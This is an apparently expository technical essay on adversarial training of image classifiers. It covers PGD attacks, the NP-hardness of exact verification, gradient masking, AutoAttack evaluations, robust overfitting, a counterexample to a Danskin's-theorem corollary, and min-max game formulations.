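The loss can have many local maxima around each image, so a gradient search can stop at a low one. To compare their heights, Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each example, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, even though the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the latter.

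If all the local maxima are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the search finds. This is why Mądry and colleagues consider the inner problem tractable in practice. They also conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

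The experiment measures the loss that a gradient search reaches from typical starting points. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. Suppose that PGD reaches such a maximum only if 20 particular pixels all start in the correct half of their intervals. About one starting point in a million does so, which leaves a 91% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss the maximum. A higher maximum could lie in any of a great many regions of this size, because the 20 pixels can be chosen from 784.

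### What an adversarial accuracy measures

Any perturbation that an attack finds belongs to the perturbation set S, so

L(θ, x + δ_found, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The loss under attack is therefore only a lower bound on the robust loss. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the true worst case, because a failed attack does not prove that no successful perturbation exists. In Mądry and colleagues' original results, this bound tightened considerably as the search became more thorough.

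| Data set | Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 restart | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1 restart | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | None | 87.3% |
| | Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

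MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the longest search made the network misclassify about 390 images that it had classified correctly under the shortest one. This is compatible with the tight clusters of losses, because a small difference in loss can change the prediction when the network's top two classes have nearly equal scores, and the 100,000-restart experiment covered very few images.

The choice of attack can matter even more than the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues also computed perturbations on a copy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on unaltered images, then tested the robust network on the perturbed images. Its accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as without an attack. This test alone would have suggested that the network was nearly immune, but an attack computed directly on the robust network could fool it on more than half the images.

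Training against an exact attack could still produce a poor classifier, because the lowest achievable robust loss may be high. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached lower robust losses.

### Why exact search is hard

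Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so it passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with 0. The network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units receive positive values, and linear programming can find the highest output in that region. But a network with n of these units can have up to 2ⁿ such regions.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided checking every combination of ReLU cases by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the calculation required it. They proved properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, including that small perturbations of certain inputs would not change the advice. Each network had 300 ReLUs, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Their algorithm can still take exponential time, which they explained by arguing that the verification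 problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

A short construction in the same spirit shows where the difficulty comes from. In the NP-complete problem 3SAT, one has m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅" and must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies them all. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so that the inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around a uniform grey image. For clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of its three terms, with 1 − xᵢ standing for "not xᵢ". Now take the network

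F(x) = Σⱼ [1 − ReLU(1 − sⱼ)] + Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ)].

Each term of the first sum is at most 1, and equals 1 only if sⱼ is at least 1. Each term of the second sum is at most ½, and equals ½ only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The maximum of F is therefore m + n/2 if all the clauses can be satisfied together, and lower otherwise. If F is the score of a wrong class, finding the worst perturbation solves 3SAT.

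Finding the worst case can be hard even when a network has few inputs or an approximate answer is enough. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for ReLU networks with only four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the output of such a network ever reaches 0 is NP-complete, and even distinguishing a minimum of 0 from one well above it is NP-hard. The interval is hard to search because each layer can fold it in half, and 30 folds can produce more than 500 million separate peaks.

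Unless P = NP, these theorems rule out any efficient method that solves the inner maximisation exactly for every ReLU network. They concern the hardest networks, so a particular trained network may be much easier. Whether PGD comes close to the worst perturbation on a given network is an empirical question.

### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can also fail on a network whose worst perturbation is easy to find, if the gradients carry little usable information. This problem is called gradient masking.

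Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image a score of 2 in favour of the correct label. The slope of the logistic loss then has size about 0.12. Multiplying the score by 100 changes no prediction, so the true worst-case accuracy stays the same. But the slope shrinks to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The sign of a zero gradient is also 0, so PGD stays at its random starting point, and the measured adversarial accuracy rises to roughly the accuracy on randomly perturbed images. An attacker can avoid this problem by minimising the score in favour of the correct label directly, instead of maximising the loss.

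Randomness can also obscure the gradient. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with a filter, both in training and in use. An ordinary attack computes its gradient for one draw of the noise, but the network then classifies the attacked image with a different draw. A stronger attack, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many draws. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, the network with the noise and filter classified 36.5% of images correctly under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, but only 18.9% under EoT. Without this defence it classified 0.2% correctly under either attack, so part of the gain remained under EoT.

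### Re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Researchers often tested their own defences with weak or badly tuned attacks, which made the results difficult to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed this in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other a ratio of score differences that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The third looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

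The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare published defences. In April 2026 it listed a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues with 44.04% accuracy under attack, not far below the 45.8% they originally reported. Several other defences did far worse, including three networks with about 90% accuracy on unaltered images that scored less than 0.3% under attack. An ordinarily trained network scored 0%. PGD training has therefore held up well against attacks designed years later, which gives some support to the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, at least for networks trained with PGD.

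AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench also records the best known accuracy, meaning the lowest that any attack has achieved. One defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% after evaluators added perturbations computed on the network from which the defence was built. Another defence's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% with more attack restarts.

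Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, criticise the attacks for not checking the quality of their solutions. They ran two of AutoAttack's attacks for many more steps than the default on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a larger data set. The attacks often found their best perturbation only after the default limit, and for some images even the longer limit may have been too short. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a simpler 30-step attack, derived without AutoAttack's heuristics, gave almost the same accuracies as AutoAttack on several networks. This agreement is reassuring, but both attacks could miss the same isolated maximum.

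AutoAttack in its usual form can greatly overestimate the robustness of randomised defences. Stalder and colleagues combined their noise and filter with adversarial training, which raised one network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. When the attack averaged over the noise, the accuracy was 62.36%, so more than half the apparent improvement disappeared.

### The collapse of one-step training

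PGD multiplies the computation needed for training, so a single gradient step is an attractive substitute for the inner maximisation. Mądry and colleagues found that it works reasonably well for small ε, where the loss is nearly linear and a single step finds perturbations similar to PGD's. For large ε, their networks learned to recognise the narrow range of perturbations that the fast gradient sign method produces. These networks did badly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD.

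Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter revived one-step training in 2020 with *Fast is better than free*. They began each attack at a random point, as PGD does, and came close to the results of PGD training with a small fraction of the computation. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 43.21% robust accuracy, less than a point below that of Mądry and colleagues. They also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to almost zero partway through training while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises.

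This is possible because training lowers the loss only at the point where the attack lands. That can happen because the network becomes more robust throughout the ball, or because its loss curves so that the gradient at the start leads to a harmless point. Suppose the loss along the direction of the attack is 0.1 + 4δ(1 − δ), for δ between 0 and 1. The gradient at 0 is positive, so a full step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is again 0.1. The maximum, 1.1, is halfway along, but the parameter update uses only the loss at δ = 1 and so does not correct it. PGD with small steps would stop near the maximum, and the next update would lower the loss there.

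The danger grows with the radius in a comparison on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. For networks trained with N-FGSM, which takes one step from a noisy starting point, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the following accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Radius ε | N-FGSM training | 10-step PGD training |
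|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.68% | 23.78% |
| 12/255 | 14.57% | 15.61% |
| 16/255 | 10.30% | 10.93% |
| 32/255 | 0.00% | 4.13% |

Up to a radius of 16/255, one-step training is only about a point worse than PGD training. At 32/255 it loses all robustness, while the PGD-trained network retains a little. A modified one-step method in the same comparison avoided this collapse and reached 3.46%, so a single step doesn't necessarily fail at this radius. When standard one-step training does fail, monitoring only the loss on one-step perturbations won't reveal it, because training keeps that loss low.

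### Robust overfitting

An accurate inner search would still leave a gap between the images used in training and new ones. Let R be the average robust loss on new data and R̂ the average on the training data. Let R̂_attack be the average loss on the perturbations that the training attack finds. Then

R = R̂_attack + (R̂ − R̂_attack) + (R − R̂).

Training directly lowers only R̂_attack. The first bracket is the amount by which the attack's loss falls short of the exact worst case. It is never negative, and gradient masking can make it large. The second bracket is the difference between the worst-case loss on new data and on the training data. Nothing about the optimisation, including convexity, guarantees that this difference is small.

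Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that this second gap can grow substantially during adversarial training. After a certain point, the robust loss on training images keeps falling while robustness on test images gets worse. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that accuracy on unaltered test images stays stable during this decline, so one has to attack images outside the training set to notice it.

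Rice and colleagues recommended stopping training early, when accuracy under attack on held-out images is highest. They found that this matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate training methods proposed since PGD training. Their network on RobustBench scores 53.42%, about nine points more than the one by Mądry and colleagues, although it is also twice as wide. The best classifier is not the one with the lowest training objective, because solving the min-max problem more exactly on the training set can lower accuracy under attack on new images.

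More data reduces the gap itself. According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective remedy so far is to train on large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Of two RobustBench networks of the same common size, one trained with 1 million synthetic images scored 60.73%, and a later one trained with 20 million scored 67.31%. Their training procedures also differ, so the extra images may not account for the whole improvement.

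### The current state of adversarial accuracy

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The result came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A modified version of their network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to the modification.

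More recent work has not clearly surpassed this. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. Stalder and colleagues claim to improve on the previous best by 0.6 points, but their abstract ranks the method second under AutoAttack and third overall. Their defence is also randomised, and RobustBench excludes such defences because evaluating them reliably is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

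Since the work of Mądry and colleagues, the best accuracy has risen by almost 30 points, but the attack used in training has barely changed. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of PGD instead of 7, along with a much larger network, 300 million synthetic images, and a loss that balances accuracy on perturbed and unaltered images. The small change in the attack suggests that a poor inner search was not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. In their experience, a 40-step PGD attack gives accuracies only about one point higher than AutoAttack, so any shortfall in PGD that known attacks can reveal is small for networks trained this way.

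Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% adversarial accuracy. They estimate that, even with unlimited data, reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, the largest of which used a little over 10²¹ operations.

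They also showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. In this small study, human accuracy was also around 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. An image labelled "horse", for example, could stop looking like a horse without any pixel changing by more than 8 levels. The perturbation set therefore contains changes that should alter the classifier's answer, and a classifier that kept the original label across the whole set would be wrong about those images.

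## Why a gradient taken at the worst perturbation can raise the robust loss

PGD training holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the parameters. After the update a different perturbation may be the worst one, so it isn't obvious that the robust loss has fallen. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s and a corollary of their own. The theorem is correct, but the corollary is false, even if the attacker always finds the perturbation that maximises the loss.

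### Danskin's theorem

For one example (x, y), let φ(θ) be the robust loss and let S*(θ) contain every perturbation that attains it. The theorem has three conditions:

- S is closed and bounded.
- L is differentiable in θ for every δ in S.
- The gradient ∇θL varies continuously with θ and δ together.

It does not require convexity. Under these conditions φ has a directional derivative in every direction d, equal to

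φ′(θ; d) = max over δ in S*(θ) of d·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y).

A directional derivative is the rate at which φ starts to change as θ moves along d. It is one-sided, so the rate along −d need not be the negative of the rate along d.

We can see why the formula holds by moving θ a short distance t along d. The loss at each of the worst perturbations changes by about t times d·∇θL. The robust loss is at least as high as each of these losses, so it rises at least as fast as the fastest-rising one. It can't rise any faster, because a perturbation that becomes the worst after a tiny step must lie close to one that was already the worst, and so has nearly the same gradient.

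If the worst perturbation δ* is unique, the maximum has a single term, so φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇θL at δ*. Training on the perturbed input computes this gradient, and a small enough step against it lowers the robust loss if it is nonzero. Papers on adversarial training often omit the condition that δ* be unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for instance, presents the gradient formula as a general consequence of Danskin's theorem, although it warns that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is inexact.

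### A bound in the wrong direction

Let g be the gradient at any one worst perturbation, and suppose it is not zero. According to the corollary of Mądry and colleagues, −g is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. Their proof applies the theorem with d = g. Since g is one of the gradients over which the maximum runs,

φ′(θ; g) ≥ g·g = ‖g‖² > 0.

This is true, and it shows that the robust loss rises along +g. They conclude that it must fall along −g, which would follow if φ were differentiable, but tied worst perturbations can give φ a kink. With d = −g, the theorem gives

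φ′(θ; −g) ≥ −‖g‖².

Descent requires a negative upper bound on the directional derivative of the robust loss. That derivative is a maximum over all the worst perturbations, so the gradient at one of them gives only a lower bound.

The same argument works when the inner problem is a minimum, and an appendix to *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it in that form. The directional derivative along −g is then a minimum over the tied gradients, so it is at most −‖g‖², and −g is a descent direction.

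The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) give a counterexample with one parameter θ, loss θδ and δ between −1 and 1. The robust loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation. Picking δ = 1 gives the gradient g = 1, and a step along −1 raises |θ|. However, θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered the loss. An example needs a second parameter to show that the update can raise the robust loss when another direction would lower it.

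### A step that raises the loss at any step size

Suppose the attacker has three perturbations, with losses 2θ₁ + θ₂, −θ₁ + θ₂ and a constant −5. (The negative values are harmless, since adding 5 to all three losses would not change any gradient.) The robust loss is

φ(θ) = max(2θ₁ + θ₂, −θ₁ + θ₂, −5).

At θ = (0, 0) the first two perturbations tie with a loss of 0, and their gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The table shows the effect of a step of size s from this point, for s up to 2.5.

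| Step | First loss | Second loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −s(2, 1) | −5s | s | s |
| −s(−1, 1) | s | −2s | s |
| −s(0, 1) | −s | −s | −s |

The update raises the robust loss whichever of the two worst perturbations the attacker returns, and a smaller step size only makes the rise smaller. The gradients at the two perturbations have a negative inner product, −2 + 1 = −1, so training on one perturbation lowers the loss there but raises it at the other. Because both perturbations attain the maximum loss before the update, an increase at either one raises the robust loss. By Danskin's formula, −g is certain to be a descent direction only if g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst perturbation.

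A direction that lowers the loss at all the worst perturbations can be found from the convex hull of the tied gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Here the hull is the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), and its shortest vector is (0, 1), which is two thirds of (−1, 1) plus one third of (2, 1). In general, the shortest vector v in the hull satisfies v·g ≥ ‖v‖² for every tied gradient g. If v is nonzero, a small step along −v therefore lowers the loss at every worst perturbation, and no other direction lowers φ faster per unit of distance. If v is zero, φ does not have a negative derivative in any direction.

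### Why convexity still rescues the method

The function φ in this example is convex, so non-convexity does not cause the failure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains a second version of Danskin's theorem for convex losses, under which the subgradients of φ are exactly the vectors in the convex hull of the tied gradients. The gradient at each worst perturbation is therefore a subgradient. (That paper changes variables before applying the theorem, because the loss of its Gaussian model is not convex in the mean and covariance.) Short subgradient steps approach the minimum even when they raise the loss, as happens in this example.

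The nearest minimiser of φ is (0, −5), at a squared distance of 25 from the origin. After a step of −s(2, 1) the squared distance is

(2s)² + (5 − s)² = 25 − 10s + 5s²,

which is below 25 for every s between 0 and 2. With s = 0.1 the robust loss rises from 0 to 0.1, while the squared distance falls to 24.05.

At the new point, only the second perturbation is worst, and two steps against its gradient lead to (0, −0.3), where the losses tie again at −0.3. The pattern then repeats. If the attacker returns the first perturbation at every tie, training reaches the minimum of −5 after 51 steps, and the robust loss rises on 17 of them. Following the shortest vector with the same step size takes 50 steps. The detours add only one step here because the attack keeps returning whichever perturbation the last update left with the higher loss.

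### What remains without convexity

When L is not convex in θ, the gradient at a worst perturbation may say nothing about where the minimum lies. A weaker inequality survives if L is smooth, meaning that ∇θL changes by at most C times the distance that θ moves:

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ) − (C/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The last term is negligible when θ′ is nearby but can be very large when it is far away. A short step is now guaranteed to move closer to the best parameters only if the excess loss is greater than C/2 times the squared distance to them. This condition may not hold anywhere, and if it does, it is usually in a region that nobody knows how to find.

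One can still prove convergence to near-stationary points. A point is near-stationary if it is close to another point at which the robust loss falls only very slowly in every direction. Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy showed in 2018 that random subgradient steps reach such points for functions that obey this kind of inequality. The guaranteed tolerance after T steps is proportional to T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps. The robust loss at a stationary point can also be high. For example, the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has a zero gradient at a = b = 0, where the loss is 1, although the minimum is 0.

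ReLU networks don't satisfy even the smoothness condition, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. If a unit's output lowers the loss, the loss can look like −max(0, θ), which falls at rate 1 just to the right of 0. Standard software returns a gradient of 0 at θ = 0, so no value of C makes the inequality true there. Mądry and colleagues reply that the points without a gradient have measure zero, so training will never land on one. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that the gradient may not exist, but smoothness concerns how much the gradient changes over a whole step, and one step can cross many kinks.

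### Danskin's Descent Direction

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed the error in the corollary with a counterexample in which a descent step using the gradient at an optimal perturbation raises the robust loss at any learning rate. They also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for the shortest vector in the convex hull.

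A perturbation set can contain infinitely many worst perturbations, so DDi works with a finite sample of M of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which describes the method for language-processing models, sets it out as follows. One computes the parameter gradients g₁, …, g_M at the M perturbations and then chooses non-negative weights α₁, …, α_M that add up to 1. The best weights make

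‖α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M‖²

as small as possible, and the update goes against the resulting average. Finding the weights is a small convex problem with M unknowns. The expensive part is that every extra perturbation needs its own attack and its own gradient with respect to all the parameters.

Latorre and colleagues compare DDi with PGD on a synthetic problem, for 50 updates, and on CIFAR-10, where they train the 18-layer network ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, they report that DDi gives a steeper early rise in robustness and more stable training. These results are for the networks that the theory covers, which have smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch). The early lead is a modest result because robust overfitting can undo it later in training.

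They concede that PGD training still does better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers of the time used, and that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem fails for ReLUs because the loss is not differentiable everywhere. With batch normalisation, the loss on one image during training also depends on the other images in the batch, so the robust loss is no longer an average of separate maxima, one per image, and the analysis above does not directly apply.

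### How often ties matter

Exact ties between conflicting gradients should almost never occur at a randomly chosen θ. Under Danskin's conditions, φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that within a small region it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable almost everywhere.

Unlike a random choice of θ, training pushes θ towards the kinks, because it lowers the highest loss until another perturbation becomes equally bad. For example, the robust loss of a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and robust training drives the weights of useless inputs to exactly zero.

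Near-ties can do the same damage as exact ties. If the worked example starts at θ = (0.01, 0) instead of the origin, the first perturbation has a loss of 0.02 and the second has −0.01, so the worst one is unique and −(2, 1) is a descent direction. The robust loss falls until the step size s reaches 0.005, where the second perturbation becomes the worst, and then rises. Any step size above 0.03 leaves the robust loss higher than it was at the start. The derivative describes only an infinitesimal step, so it doesn't guarantee that the finite steps used in training will lower the loss.

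Near-ties seem to be common in networks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search for the worst perturbation many times, they found well-separated perturbations with very similar losses. Cevher presents plots of the same pattern in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, under the heading "Optimized perturbations are typically not unique!"

But the distances and losses aren't enough to tell whether these ties are harmful, because a tie is harmful only if the parameter gradients conflict. Two perturbed copies of a picture of a frog still share a label and most of their content, so an update that helps with one will plausibly help with the other. Each update also averages over a whole batch, so falls in loss on the other images can offset a rise on one. Cevher, who co-wrote the DDi paper, remarks that in practice the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter. This fits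 the steady fall in training loss under PGD, and we would expect it if later attacks find the neglected perturbations, as in the three-step cycle above.

### Attacks that stop short of the maximum

So far the attacker has always found a worst perturbation. PGD may stop at a lower local maximum, and then even the convex theory, which assumes a worst perturbation, no longer applies. Liang and colleagues point out that networks with non-smooth activations need a more general version of Danskin's theorem, which still requires at least one truly optimal perturbation to produce a subgradient. In their example, a suboptimal perturbation yields a gradient of zero and training halts. The same would happen in the worked example if the attacker always returned the third perturbation. Its loss is a constant −5, so its gradient is zero and θ would stay at the origin, where the robust loss is 0.

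Mądry and colleagues defend the use of local maxima by replacing S with a smaller set S′, in which the perturbation found is the worst, and applying the theorem to S′. An update then makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. The problem with ties applies here too. S′ also changes at every update, and progress against a succession of different small sets need not add up to progress against the whole of S.

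To measure how well an attack has done, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an ℓ∞ ball it is

c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ)·∇ₓL = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − δ·∇ₓL,

with the gradient taken at x + δ. This is the further increase in loss that a linear approximation at the current perturbation predicts. It is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient vanishes or if every coordinate of δ is already at the end of its interval that the gradient favours.

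If the loss is concave in δ, its graph never rises above any of its tangents, so c(δ) is an upper bound on the shortfall from the true maximum. On the loss 0.1 + 4δ(1 − δ), for δ between 0 and 1, c would expose the one-step attack that lands at δ = 1. The gradient there is −4, which gives c = 4, while the actual shortfall is 1. Without concavity, c = 0 is much weaker evidence that the attack found the maximum, since c is zero at any stationary point, even a local minimum of the loss. Masked gradients are so small that c is close to zero wherever the attack stops.

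Large values of the criterion are still a useful warning that an attack has converged poorly. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) uses them this way for networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under perturbation. It interprets them as a sign of a rugged loss, on which successive attack steps point in different directions.

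Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for training with attacks whose FOSC is at most τ. It has three assumptions:

- The gradients of L in θ and in x change at bounded rates. In particular, ∇θL changes by at most B per unit of distance in x.
- Within each perturbation ball, L is μ-strongly concave in x, so it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −μ.
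- The gradient computed on a random batch has variance at most σ².

Let Δ be the gap between the initial average robust loss and its minimum, and let Λ be a constant that combines the bounds on the gradients with μ. With a suitable step size, the squared gradient of the average robust loss, averaged over T updates, is in expectation at most

4σ√(ΛΔ/T) + 2B²τ/μ.

More training shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on the quality of the attack. Under strong concavity, an attack with FOSC at most τ stops within √(τ/μ) of the worst perturbation, so its parameter gradient is off by at most B√(τ/μ). The second term is twice the square of this maximum error.

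This theorem relies mainly on strong concavity. A strongly concave function has exactly one maximiser over a ball, so ties cannot occur and the robust loss is differentiable. Assuming strong concavity therefore removes the problem with the corollary. For ReLU classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the assumption is never true. Inside each linear region the class scores are linear in x, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss there is convex in x and cannot be strongly concave. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing distributionally robust optimisation, where a penalty on large perturbations can make the objective strongly concave, but their own objective uses a fixed ball and has no such penalty. For the smoothness assumption, they cite work on very wide networks, whose losses are approximately smooth.

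Their experiments support the criterion better than the theorem does. They attacked an adversarially trained 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Accuracy fell steadily as FOSC approached zero, so better-converged attacks were stronger. When they varied the step size of the training attack, the networks whose training perturbations had FOSC values closest to zero were the most robust, even though the loss distributions looked almost the same for every step size.

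However, replacing PGD with the weaker, one-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 of 120 training passes made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a schedule that stops each attack once its FOSC falls below a target, and lowers the target from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 passes. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.70%, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under an attack that maximises a difference between class scores, the gain was smaller, from 46.8% to 47.27%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.03%. The benefit of weak early attacks is hard to explain with a theory in which every error in the inner maximisation adds to the final error. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples may keep a network from learning useful features early in training, but they leave the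 interaction between early and late training as an open problem.

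## The game between classifier and attacker, and why the order of play matters

So far the attacker has been a subroutine that returns a perturbation for each setting of θ. If we treat it as a player instead, adversarial training becomes a two-player zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the classifier loses. In the min-max objective the attacker moves last, which is realistic because someone attacking a deployed network can often study it first. Training, however, alternates between the players, and it isn't obvious that this leads to a solution of the game, whichever player moves last.

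### How randomising closes the gap

Suppose the classifier can choose model P or Q, and the attacker can brighten or darken an image. The losses are as follows.

| | Brighten | Darken |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | 6 |
| Model Q | 3 | 0 |

If the classifier commits first, its best choice is Q, and the attacker then brightens the image, causing a loss of 3. If the attacker commits first, the classifier can always choose a model with a loss of 0. The min-max value is therefore 3 and the max-min value is 0.

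Each player can instead choose at random, with probabilities that the other player knows. A classifier that uses P one third of the time has an expected loss of 2 against either perturbation. An attacker who brightens two thirds of the time inflicts an expected loss of 2 on either model. Both values are now 2, so the order of play no longer matters. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. The expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, so it is convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the attacker's.

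Sion's theorem extends this to infinite sets of choices. It also requires less than the convex–concave condition given earlier. The loss only has to be quasi-convex in the classifier's choice, meaning that the choices with a loss below any given level form a convex set, and quasi-concave in the attacker's choice, meaning that the choices with a loss above any given level form a convex set. If the loss is smooth and fully convex–concave, gradient methods can also compute the solution efficiently, as Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) explain in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*.

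Randomising protects the classifier only if the attacker cannot see which model was drawn. An attacker who could see it would raise the expected loss in the example to 4, which is worse than always using Q. A random choice between two networks differs from a single network with averaged parameters. For instance, averaging the two perfect solutions of the two-weight network a·b·x gives a network that always outputs 0.

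### Why "saddle point problem" can mislead

Mądry and colleagues call adversarial training a saddle point problem. In game theory, a saddle point is a pair of choices (θ*, δ*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

L(θ*, δ) ≤ L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*) for all allowed θ and δ.

When both orders of play have an optimal solution, a saddle point exists if and only if the two orders give the same value. The game may have no saddle point if the classifier is a neural network.

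Daskalakis and colleagues give a simple game without a saddle point. The classifier picks x and the attacker picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². If the attacker moves second, it picks whichever end of the interval is further from x, so the robust loss is max(x, 1 − x)², which is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ¼. If the attacker moves first, the classifier copies y and the loss is zero. If the players take turns giving their best replies, the attacker picks 1, the classifier moves to 1, the attacker moves to 0, the classifier moves to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

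The robust loss in this game is nevertheless convex, and short subgradient steps on it approach x = ½. This is the solution that a classifier facing a well-informed attacker needs, and it exists even though the game has no saddle point. The term can therefore suggest that adversarial training looks for a point where both players are content to stay, when the aim is only to make the robust loss small. (Letting the attacker randomise equally between 0 and 1 restores equality at ¼. The classifier doesn't have to randomise because the loss is already convex in x.)

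### A linear classifier that never settles

Taking turns can fail for linear classifiers too, even if both players always find their best reply. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study training that alternates between two moves. The attacker finds the worst perturbation of each example for the current weights, and the learner then finds the weights that minimise the loss on only those perturbed examples.

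In their data model, feature xᵢ has mean μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the features are independent once the label is known. The learner minimises the expected hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖₂², and the attacker can change every feature by at most ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| > ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can move the means of the two classes onto or past each other.

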